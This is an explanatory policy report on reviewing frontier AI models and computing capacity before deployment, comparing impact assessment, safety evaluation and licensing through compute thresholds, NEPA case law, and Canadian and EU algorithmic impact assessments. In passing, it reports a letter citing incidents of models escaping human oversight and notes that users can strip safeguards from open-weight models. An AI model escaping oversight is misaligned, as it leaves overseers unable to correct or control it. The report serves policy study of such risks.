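# Reviewing Frontier AI and Computing Capacity Before Deployment: Impact Assessment, Safety Evaluation and Licensing Compared

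## What a review before deployment is and what it can examine

A prospective review examines an activity's likely effects and must happen before the activity goes ahead. Governments have required such reviews of large infrastructure for decades. For instance, before a US federal agency approves a dam or highway that would significantly affect the environment, it must study the effects, compare alternatives and publish the results. Whether a similar review could work for the most capable AI models, and for the computing capacity that trains and runs them, is a newer question, and the answer depends a good deal on what a reviewer would have to examine and when.

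Engineers can describe a dam almost completely before construction, but developers cannot describe an AI model that fully before they build it. They learn much of what the model can do by testing it after training, they keep changing it after release, and some release copies that nobody can recall.

### Frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering questions about chemistry. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for highly capable models that could have abilities that severely threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They chose the word "could" because many precautions have to start before anyone knows whether a given model has such abilities.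 They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use.

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers begin by collecting and filtering data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a leading system built from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fitting a model to data in this way is called a training run.

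The next stage is post-training, in which developers train the model further on selected examples, reward good answers and penalise bad ones, and alternate this with tests until the model meets their specifications. They then connect it to other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it browse the web and work as an agent (pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision).

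The finished system can be deployed internally or externally. In internal deployment, the company's own staff use it, either before a public release or without one. In external deployment, customers or the public use it, usually through a website or a programming interface, and the weights stay on machines the developer controls. The developer can then tighten the safeguards later or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model and that users can remove its safeguards more easily.

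### Compute and thresholds

Compute means the chips, data centres and processing time used to train and run models. The unit for a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and the laws use the total for the whole run. FLOP per second, which is easily confused with it, measures a chip's speed. If a developer has 100,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

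A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP for models that pose what the Act terms systemic risks, while American bills tend to use 10^26. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is about twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The first model Epoch AI placed above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at roughly 4.6 × 10^26.

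Legislators like compute thresholds because compute tracks ability fairly well and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, a rate at which it increases tenfold in about 17 months. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. By then a fixed threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier, so a regulator would have to raise it or review a great many models.

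Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but marked the figure as speculative, with a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which straddles the American threshold. Ability also comes increasingly from sources other than the size of the original training run. Developers get large gains from post-training and from letting a model reason for longer during use, and they can train a small model cheaply on the answers of a large one.

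Governments have other ways to decide which models need a review. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank study, notes that European regulators can designate smaller models directly. The White House's 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency select models by their scores on classified tests of hacking ability. Such tests track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they require a model to test, so they are of little use for deciding which training runs to examine in advance.

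### Five points at which a review could fall

The earliest point for a review is before a data centre is built, when the site, size, power supply and cooling are still undecided and the project can still be dropped. At this stage a reviewer can estimate electricity and water demand with some confidence, but can say very little about models, since the owner may not know which ones the data centre will run over its lifetime.

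Before a training run starts, the developer can still change the amount of compute, remove dangerous material from the data, better protect the weights against theft, or decide not to train the model. But the reviewer has only plans and forecasts to examine, and forecasts can miss new abilities, which sometimes emerge unpredictably. A review at this stage therefore tends to focus more on the developer's precautions than on the model itself.

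At internal deployment the model exists and testers can examine it. The open questions are which staff may use it, for which tasks, with what access to the company's systems and under what monitoring. Even if the company never releases the model, an agent with access to the company's systems can do damage, and thieves can steal the weights. Outsiders also know least about this stage. In September 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in a letter to the Senate that asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". The signatories cited recent incidents in which models had escaped human oversight.

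When people talk about reviewing AI, most mean a review before public release. At that point, the developer can still choose the release date, the first users, the safeguards and the form of access. For an open-weight model, this is the last point at which a review can prevent anything, because reviewers would find any later problems only after copies had spread.

The last point is major modification, when a developer retrains a released model or gives it new tools. The developer can still hold back the change and keep offering the old version, but someone has to decide which changes count as major. Epoch AI's projections treat the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the company made R1 by post-training V3. But R1 was trained to reason at length, so a reviewer who had cleared V3 would have had good reason to look again. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House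 of Representatives, compute from any "substantial modification" would count towards the 10^26 threshold, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). In the July version of the bill, a new official at the Commerce Department would write the criteria for "substantial".

Between the data centre stage and public release, a reviewer learns more about the model, but fewer decisions remain open. No single point is best on both counts, and much of the disagreement over timing is about whether it is worse to know less about the model or to have fewer options.

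### Three kinds of review

Reviews also differ in what triggers them, what they examine, who carries them out, and what legal force their findings have.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. It covers a plan's likely effects on people and their surroundings, as well as the alternatives, including doing nothing. Its legal force is deliberately weak. The agency must consider and publish the study, but may then approve the plan anyway.

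Safety evaluation is technical testing of whether a model has dangerous abilities, whether it behaves dangerously, and how well its safeguards withstand attack. This is a narrower subject, and testers can examine it in much more depth. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. The law firm DWT (2026) describes CAISI's focus as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Tests of that sort would not cover effects on employment or on a town's water supply, however large.

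Under licensing, nobody may carry out an activity until a regulator approves it, and the regulator approves only applicants who meet a standard.

| | Impact assessment | Safety evaluation | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | A pending public decision, such as a permit, with possibly significant effects | A plan to use or release a model, under an agreement or a law | Any plan to carry out the restricted activity |
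| What does it examine? | Likely effects and alternatives | Dangerous abilities, behaviour and safeguards | Whether developer and model meet a set standard |
| Who carries it out? | The deciding agency, often with studies from the applicant | The developer, a government body or outside testers | A regulator, or assessors whom it authorises |
| What force has the finding? | The agency must consider it but may still approve | None by itself; the developer decides | Without approval the activity is illegal |

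Actual proposals mix these pure types. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for compulsory testing by qualified third parties, modelled on aviation safety, and for a government power to block releases that present unacceptable risks. His proposal uses safety evaluation as its method and has legal force close to that of a licence.

A power to block deployment and a licence requirement are similar, but they differ when the government does nothing. If a law provides only a power to block, the developer may go ahead unless the government acts, whereas a licence requirement makes the developer wait for approval. A fast, well-staffed regulator might make much the same decisions under either system. If the regulator is slow, a power to block leaves the public exposed to a model that no official has cleared, while a licence requirement prevents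 the developer from selling a finished model.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. CSIS traces the second Trump administration's first interest in government review before release to that episode. The order that followed in June made testing before release voluntary and, by its own terms, cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing.

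Members of Congress then took up stronger measures. Alongside the FRONTIER Act in the House, Senate negotiators worked on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and have federal law override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). They also debated letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal had a separate AI bill and were pressing the leadership for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation.

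There are five competing positions on review before deployment. Advocates of impact assessment want a public study of an AI system's likely effects, and of the alternatives to it, before a decision is made, but the findings would not bind that decision. Others want to review data centres and training runs because they think plans cost least to change before the money is spent. Supporters of safety evaluation without a veto want expert testers involved early and often, and rely on the testers' findings to change what developers do. Supporters of licensing reply that a company under commercial pressure may release a dangerous model whatever the tests show, unless a regulator can refuse permission. Opponents of any compulsory review before release expect it to delay useful technology because of poor forecasts, and would rather leave testing voluntary and deal with harms under the general law.

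## How environmental impact assessment works for infrastructure

People who want impact assessments for AI are borrowing from the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), the 1970 law behind US reviews of dams and highways. NEPA, which appears in the U.S. Code under *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires an agency's "detailed statement" to cover five things: reasonably foreseeable effects, unavoidable harms, a reasonable range of alternatives, the relationship between short-term use of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The last item would not cover a private company's release of open-weight models, even if the release is irreversible, because Congress narrowed it in 2023 from resources in general to federal ones, and the company commits none.

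### Deciding which projects need a study

A review begins only if there is a "major federal action", which the U.S. Code defines as an action that the agency in charge determines to be subject to substantial federal control and responsibility. Federal money for a highway usually qualifies, as does a federal permit for a private mine. A private project with minimal federal funding or involvement does not qualify, and neither does a decision in which officials have no discretion.

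Most decisions about AI models fall outside this definition. A company that trains a model on its own chips with its own money needs no federal approval, so there is no federal action to assess. Requiring assessments of frontier models would mean either creating a government decision for the assessments to inform or placing the duty directly on developers.

Officials choose among three levels of review for a major federal action. A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, such as routine repairs, and requires no study. More than 100,000 federal actions a year are subject to NEPA, and the vast majority end with an exclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025). If officials expect no significant effect, or do not know, they write an environmental assessment,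 a short public document that ends in either a "finding of no significant impact" or a decision to prepare a full environmental impact statement. If they can reasonably foresee a significant effect, they must prepare the full statement.

Agencies can exclude road repairs because they have watched thousands of them. An AI regulator could sort models in much the same way and exempt most of them, but nobody has comparable experience with frontier models. The U.S. Code also lets officials use existing data to choose the level of review. They need new research only if it is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and not unreasonably slow or expensive. Under the same rule, an AI reviewer could often decline to commission new tests, even where the existing ones were poor.

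### The Early Winters ski resort

In 1978 the company Methow Recreation applied to build a resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. It wanted to use about 3,900 acres of public land and 1,165 acres of its own. The Forest Service's decision on whether to issue a permit was a major federal action. The Supreme Court described what followed in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989).

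The agency first had to decide which effects, places and alternatives to study, a step called scoping. The Forest Service, working with state and county officials, included the valley below the mountain as well as the ski slopes, because the resort would lead to hotels and houses there. Today the notice that opens a full study must also ask the public for comments on alternatives and impacts.

Officials then compared five levels of development, from "no action", meaning no resort, to a ski area with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers at a time. They found that even without a resort, wood stoves, fireplaces and cars would eventually push the valley's air quality below state standards unless the county took steps to prevent it. Readers could therefore separate the pollution the resort would add from the pollution expected without it. In a study of an AI model, the no-action case would be to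 withhold the model, and the baseline would have to include whatever people could already do with rival models. The other alternatives might include a release to a few trusted users, or access through a website without publishing the weights.

The Forest Service circulated a draft study in 1982. Washington's Department of Game replied that the valley was a critical winter range for the state's largest migratory deer herd, with more than 30,000 mule deer in the affected area. It warned that the herd could shrink by more than half and that businesses could lose over $3 million a year. The Forest Service estimated a loss of up to 15 percent of the herd. It kept that estimate in the final study but summarised the state's view, so readers could see how far apart the two agencies were.

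The study also described mitigation, which means steps to avoid, reduce or compensate for harm. The Forest Service could route lifts and roads away from wildlife and restrict traffic in the fawning season. But most of the expected damage would come from private building in the valley, and only state and local governments could rezone land there or limit wood stoves. The Forest Service presented these measures as concepts that planners would make more specific later.

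In July 1984 the regional forester chose the second-largest option, with 16 lifts and room for 8,200 skiers, and told staff to work out mitigation with local officials. Agencies usually publish such a choice in a record of decision. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025), courts treat that record as the final act that opponents can challenge. The forester's decision did not yet allow construction. The developer still had to submit a master plan, which would get its own environmental analysis.

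If a project changes or important new information appears after the final statement, the agency may have to write a supplement. In *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council*, a 1989 dam case, the Supreme Court held that this duty continues while the agency still has a major action to take and the new information is significant enough. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), it held that approving a land-use plan completed the agency's action, so no supplement was required. Developers keep changing AI models after release, but a duty to supplement based on these cases would end at release unless the regulator kept some power over the model.

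Four groups appealed against the Early Winters decision inside the Forest Service, lost, and went to court. NEPA gives objectors no right to sue, so they used the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a judge decides whether an agency acted arbitrarily or capriciously. A magistrate found the study adequate. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found it inadequate in 1987, but a unanimous Supreme Court sided with the Forest Service in 1989. The resort's backers still abandoned it in 1995. HistoryLink, an encyclopedia of Washington State history, attributes this to financial and logistical reasons.

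### The duty is procedural

The Ninth Circuit had held that NEPA requires agencies to act against the harm they identify, so the Forest Service needed a complete mitigation plan before it could issue the permit. The Supreme Court rejected this, with Justice John Paul Stevens writing that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". An agency must discuss mitigation in enough detail for readers to judge how serious the harm is, but it need not adopt any of the measures or choose the least harmful option. Stevens wrote that the Forest Service could lawfully have decided that the benefits of skiing justified losing 15 percent, 50 percent or even all of the deer.

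Stevens still expected the procedure to affect decisions. Officials would learn of serious effects before committing money to the project. Publishing the assessment would also warn others who could act, such as a county with zoning power, and put pressure on agencies. This prediction about how officials behave can be tested against the record of past reviews.

Other laws can prohibit projects that NEPA would allow. The Supreme Court gave the example of the Endangered Species Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure that their actions are unlikely to jeopardise the survival of a protected species. An assessment that reveals such a danger can stop a project, but only because that Act forbids it. No comparable federal law covers AI models, so an assessment based on NEPA would have to rely on publicity and persuasion.

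The Ninth Circuit had also demanded a "worst case analysis" if the Forest Service could not get adequate information about the deer. An earlier federal regulation had required one, but the government had replaced it by the time of the ruling. The new rule required agencies that lacked information to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the effects by generally accepted methods. The Supreme Court held that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis, and it accepted that the old rule had put too much emphasis on highly speculative harms. Doing without a worst-case analysis may be sensible for a ski resort, but it is more doubtful for frontier models, where the gravest feared harms are also the hardest to estimate.

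### Whole programmes and accumulated effects

Reviewing projects one at a time can miss their combined damage. Ten projects may each do tolerable damage to a river but together ruin it. NEPA practice has dealt with this through programmatic review and the study of cumulative effects.

In a programmatic review, an agency assesses a policy, plan or group of related actions once, and later studies of individual projects refer back to it, which lawyers call tiering. For example, an agency might study oil leasing across a whole region and then add only the local facts for each lease. Under the 2023 amendments, agencies can rely on the programmatic analysis in later studies for five years unless substantial new circumstances or information emerge. After that, the agency must first re-evaluate the analysis and its assumptions. The European Union has a separate directive, from 2001, for assessing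 public plans and programmes.

Tiering is attractive for AI because models from different companies have many of the same effects. An agency could study what widely available coding agents do to network security, and a review of one model would then address only what was new about it. But at the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI found in training compute, the largest training runs would grow about 3,000-fold in the five years before the analysis came up for re-evaluation. Agencies would have to rely mainly on the exception for new circumstances to keep the analysis current, and somebody would have to decide when it applied.

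A programmatic review also requires an agency to have proposed a programme. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), environmental groups wanted a single study of coal development across the Northern Great Plains, but the Supreme Court refused to order one because no agency had proposed a plan for the region. AI development in the United States is in a similar position because it consists mostly of separate decisions by companies. A programmatic review could cover a federal scheme to put data centres on public land, but not the industry's general competition to build better models, unless Congress provided for it.

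Cumulative effects are those that a project adds to the effects of other past, present and expected actions. The justices in *Kleppe* said an agency must consider related proposals together if they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. Courts also objected when agencies divided one project into small pieces so that each looked harmless. In the Early Winters study, officials analyzed cumulative effects by adding up several years of smoke from the resort and from development on other land. A similar analysis for AI would cover what a model adds to the abilities that earlier models have already spread, and what happens when thousands of companies deploy it at once, neither of which can be learned by testing one model in isolation.

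### Page limits and deadlines

Congress rewrote much of NEPA in June 2023. An impact statement is now limited to 150 pages, or 300 for an extraordinarily complex project, and an environmental assessment to 75. The limits exclude citations and appendices, so an agency can still publish a great deal of material. The Early Winters study, with almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices, would have narrowly met the limit.

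Agencies now have two years to complete an impact statement and one year for an environmental assessment. After consulting the applicant, they can extend either deadline, but only by as much time as they need. If an agency is late, the project's sponsor can ask a court to set a new date, normally within 90 days of the order. This provision gives no matching right to opponents who think an agency hurried its work.

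The amendments also require agencies to let sponsors write the study under supervision. The agency must evaluate the document independently and take responsibility for its contents. Much AI testing already works in a similar way, with developers doing a large share of the work on their own models. This arrangement is safe only if the supervising officials know enough to notice what the sponsor has left out.

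Since 2023, the study has been shorter and faster, and the sponsor has had more influence over it. Advocates of AI assessment have some reason to welcome the change, because it addresses the complaint that a review has no end date. But two years is still far longer than a training run, which takes weeks or months.

### *Seven County* and the effects of other people's projects

The Supreme Court changed the law again in May 2025, in a case about the Uinta Basin Railway. Seven counties in Utah wanted an 88-mile line to carry crude oil from the basin to the national rail network. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that approves new railways, prepared an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in December 2021. The board did not study in detail the extra drilling the railway would encourage in Utah, or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

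Eagle County in Colorado and several environmental groups sued, and in August 2023 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit struck down the approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the judges reasoned that the board could refuse a railway if its environmental harm outweighed its benefits. Nobody disputed that this railway's purpose was to expand oil production, so the judges concluded that the board had to consider the effects of the extra oil.

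All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for five of them, and the law firm Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration* reproduces the core of his opinion. He called NEPA "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock". An agency must study the effects of the project under review, but it need not study projects that are separate in time or place, even if it can foresee them and they would not happen without the project under review.

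Kavanaugh also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what a study covers and in how much detail. A year earlier, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the court had ended deference to agencies on the meaning of statutes. SCOTUSblog reports that Kavanaugh distinguished the two situations by saying that in a NEPA case, the agency is using discretion that a statute has given it. Even if judges find a fault in the study, the approval can sometimes stand while the agency corrects it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*.

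Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result for a narrower reason. A railway must carry whatever lawful freight its customers bring, so the board could not have rejected this railway because of the oil, and studying the oil would have been pointless.

If Sotomayor's approach were applied to AI, the scope of a study would depend on the reviewer's powers. An agency that could block a model because criminals might misuse it would have to study misuse. Under Kavanaugh's approach, a judge might well treat a criminal's project, or another company's product built on the model, as separate in time and place from the developer's release. The agency could still choose to study these effects, but outsiders would struggle to make it do so. Much of the concern about frontier models is about what other people will do with them, so a statute that simply copied NEPA's phrase "reasonably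 foreseeable" effects might miss its main subject. It would need to name misuse and later products explicitly.

Lawyers disagree about how far the decision reaches. *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion*, from the environmental law blog Legal Planet, accuses the majority of ignoring the statute's text to achieve a policy goal, and *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* argues that the ruling curtails the study of cumulative effects. The Congressional Research Service more cautiously calls the ruling a potential departure from past practice on cumulative effects, and notes that the majority acknowledged a grey area in which a project's own indirect effects may extend to other places or later years. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes the decision, arguing that some lower courts had used a procedural duty to obstruct infrastructure. It adds that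 the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

The critics seem right that the change is large in practice. Since *Robertson*, opponents of a project have not been able to argue under NEPA that a decision was unwise, but only that the study was incomplete. Judges will now accept that argument less often. An AI assessment designed the same way would be a public document whose scope was mostly set by the agency.

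### The end of the common rules

Much of the procedure that people associate with NEPA came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality, a small White House office, issued in 1978, rather than from the statute itself. They covered the circulation of drafts, replies to opposing views, supplements and cumulative effects. The council left them almost unchanged for four decades, then revised them in 2020, 2022 and 2024 as administrations changed.

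The Council on Environmental Quality has withdrawn all of its regulations implementing the National Environmental Policy Act. President Carter had told the council to write binding rules in a 1977 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), the council concluded that it lacks authority to bind other agencies without that order. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025 and became final in January 2026. The council received about 108,000 submissions, of which some 90,000 were form letters and about 457 were unique comments, and it changed nothing in response.

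Agencies now follow their own procedures, and many issued new ones in mid-2025. The statute still requires an agency to study the impacts, consider alternatives, request comments at the start and publish the result. It does not expressly require the agency to publish a draft and answer its critics. The warning about the deer got into the Early Winters study through such an exchange. Legislators who want that exchange in an AI assessment should write it into the law, because a later president can remove rules that rest on an executive order.

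### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union adopted its first directive on environmental impact assessment in 1985. The current version dates from 2011 and had major amendments in 2014. It centres on "development consent", the decision that entitles a developer to proceed. The directive always requires an assessment for some projects, such as motorways, nuclear power stations and large dams. For others, such as ski lifts, national authorities decide whether to require one, either case by case or by thresholds, in a step called screening.

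The developer prepares a report. The authority consults the public and other public bodies, then reaches a reasoned conclusion about the project's significant environmental effects. If it grants consent, it must include that conclusion in its decision, along with any environmental conditions and, where appropriate, monitoring measures. The conclusion must still be up to date at that point. If the authority refuses consent, it must give its main reasons.

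UK planning law retains this structure. In England, regulations from 2017 forbid planning authorities from granting permission for a project that needs an assessment until they have considered the environmental information. Building a project without permission is unlawful, whoever funds it. A developer can appeal against a refusal, and objectors can ask a court to quash a permission if the authority broke the law.

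The assessment is no more binding in Europe than in the United States, and a US agency can refuse a permit on environmental grounds if its own statute allows, as the Forest Service could have done at Sandy Butte. But in Europe every listed project, even a wholly private one, needs consent from an authority that can refuse it. An AI assessment on the European model would therefore have to be paired with something close to a licence, unlike one on the American model.

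British judges have also taken a wider view of downstream effects. Surrey County Council had approved an oil-drilling site after a study that counted emissions from the site but not from burning the oil. In the *Finch* case in June 2024, the UK Supreme Court held by three votes to two that the approval was unlawful. The court reasoned that someone would inevitably burn the oil, so the emissions were an effect of the project and the council had to consider them, though it remained free to approve the wells. The US Supreme Court reached the opposite result on similar facts eleven months later.

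Even the British ruling might not cover every use of an AI model. Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority, contrasted oil with steel. Almost all oil ends up as fuel, but steel goes into so many products that their effects cannot reasonably be attributed to making the steel. A general-purpose model resembles steel because its developer cannot list its eventual uses.

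## The case for impact assessment of AI systems

Most proposals to assess AI the way governments assess dams concern software that helps an organisation make decisions about people, such as which benefit claims to investigate or which job applicants to interview. They were not written with frontier models in mind. An algorithmic impact assessment is a study of such a system's likely effects that the organisation completes before using it. Researchers developed the idea between about 2017 and 2021, and Canada and the European Union have since written versions of it into their rules.

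### What supporters expect from an assessment

In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst argues that requiring impact assessments works best when a project's effects are unknown and hard to measure, the people who could estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. He argues that algorithms meet all of these conditions. For example, a company that sells hiring software could check whether it rejects more women than men, but it may gain nothing from knowing. A duty to assess makes the company check early, while the design is still easy to change.

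Supporters also want a study that is broader than a technical test. *Assembling Accountability* (2021), from the New York research institute Data & Society, points out that a system can hurt people both when it fails and when it works as intended. Facial recognition that confuses two faces can lead to a wrongful arrest, while an accurate version can frighten people away from a protest. An accuracy test would reveal only the first danger. Environmental studies deal with mixed effects by bringing together experts such as biologists, chemists and archaeologists. A study of tenant-screening software could similarly cover privacy, discrimination and housing issues that would normally go to separate regulators. Legislators can require such a study without understanding the algorithm.

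Comparing an AI system with the alternatives matters because existing practice may be bad too. Selbst notes that nobody yet knows in detail whether a particular AI system is more or less biased than the people it would replace. Software that ranks reports of child neglect, for example, may fall short of an ideal but do better than overworked staff, or it may do worse than a simple checklist. An assessment that includes these alternatives can show how the software compares with each.

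One argument for impact assessment is that it can involve the public, partly because the people a system affects may know more about its consequences than its developers do. In San José, California, the city ran a pilot in which companies trained software on street images to detect potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. Engineers can measure how often the software recognises a tent, but people who sleep in tents know more about what tends to happen after the city finds one. According to Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the institute was already working with the city's privacy office on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

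Participation is also justified because people who bear a risk should have some say in whether others impose it, even if nobody learns anything from what they say. Critics can reply that a right to comment gives people little say. The White House council that withdrew the NEPA rules, for example, changed nothing in response to the comments it received. For participation to matter, somebody must be obliged to answer the comments, or the commenters must be able to challenge the result.

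Finally, an assessment leaves a record, which Selbst treats as a separate aim from getting developers to think about impacts early. If developers have to write down what they decided and why, investigators can later hold them to it, and legislators can learn from many records which design choices cause which problems.

### How the proposal developed

Selbst had first proposed "algorithmic impact statements" in a 2017 article on predictive policing, which uses data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. Before adopting such a tool, a police department would have to compare the effectiveness and discriminatory effects of all the available options, publish the comparison and take public comments. It could then choose any option. Selbst modeled the proposal on NEPA's impact statement, which also leaves the final choice to the agency.

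The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, extended the idea to public agencies in general. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) offered a framework to help affected communities judge whether and where automated decision systems are acceptable. An agency would conduct its own assessment of a system and publish the result before acquiring it. Outside researchers would get access to study the system over time, the public could comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment or a harmful use. The right to challenge makes this proposal stronger than the policing one.

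In his 2021 article, Selbst proposed that private companies assess the systems they create before putting them into use and keep documents that regulators could use later. Permission to proceed would not depend on the findings.

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* compared impact assessments across fields, from the environment to human rights and privacy. It identified ten components that they all share, including the event that triggers an assessment, the choice of assessors, public access and redress for harm. It deliberately recommended no single arrangement of these components, so the timing and consequences of an assessment would differ between, say, hiring and policing. But it insisted that those who design an assessment process decide openly who gains power from it. According to the report, none of the algorithmic assessments that governments had proposed or adopted by then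 dealt adequately with all ten components.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada has required its federal departments to carry out algorithmic impact assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies this requirement to technology that assists or replaces an official's judgement in decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Assessments published on the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* include those for a mental health benefit for veterans and for the recognition of vaccination certificates in the ArriveCAN border app.

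The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in October 2025, is a questionnaire that departments complete at the start of the design phase. They complete it again before launch, to check that the answers still describe the system they built, and publish that second version. The tool has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, on topics such as the kind of decision, how easily the department could reverse it, and the personal data involved. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risk.

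If the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points (60 out of 75), it deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines which of four levels the system falls in. For example, a system with 95 risk points scores 56 percent and falls in level III, "high impact". With 60 mitigation points, its score drops to about 81, or 48 percent, which is level II.

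That drop would matter because the level determines the department's duties. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a person must make the final decision. From level II upwards, the department must normally have at least one qualified expert review the system and publish at least a summary of the findings. A level III system also needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Canada therefore requires something like a licence as well as an assessment for its riskiest systems, although one part of the government grants it to another.

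Some of the scoring rules work against the aims of the assessment. Under the instructions, a department that does not know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score, which makes a system look safer when the question is about risk. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 75 mitigation points, so a department can reach the 60 it needs without earning any points for consultation.

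Departments were slow to comply. In early 2021, almost two years after the rule took effect, the Globe and Mail found that only one assessment had been submitted, by the Treasury Board itself. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* relayed that finding and added that the defence department had failed to carry out an assessment. By August 2024, 22 assessments had been published, according to *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024).

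It is hard to say how many impact assessments there should have been. Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 percent of them serve internal purposes. Many of those probably make no decision about anyone's rights. The paper also found that the register contains little information about staff training, human discretion or how officials handle uncertainty. It concluded that the register risks offering "visibility without contestability", meaning that people can see that a system exists but get no help in disputing what it does.

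The evidence that somebody reads the assessments is better. Kaye interviewed an immigration and refugee lawyer who uses them to understand the software behind decisions on his clients' cases. Some of these decisions determine whether a person may work or must live apart from a spouse. An official told Kaye that the quality of the assessments had improved but remained uneven, and departments do not have to work with the central team that knows the process best.

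The government has also corrected some faults. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed peer review and the timing of publication among the problems. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in April 2023 then required departments to publish the assessment and the peer review findings before launch. None of this shows how often an assessment led a department to change or abandon a system.

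### The European fundamental rights assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act puts the duty to assess impacts on the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, rather than on the company that built it. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services when they use systems the Act classes as high-risk. It also covers firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, are exempt.

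Suppose a pension authority wants AI to help decide who qualifies for a disability pension. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, it must describe the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. It must explain how staff will oversee the system and what the authority will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The authority must finish the assessment before it first uses the system and send the results to the national regulator on a standard form. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the system's provider, but it must update anything that goes out of date.

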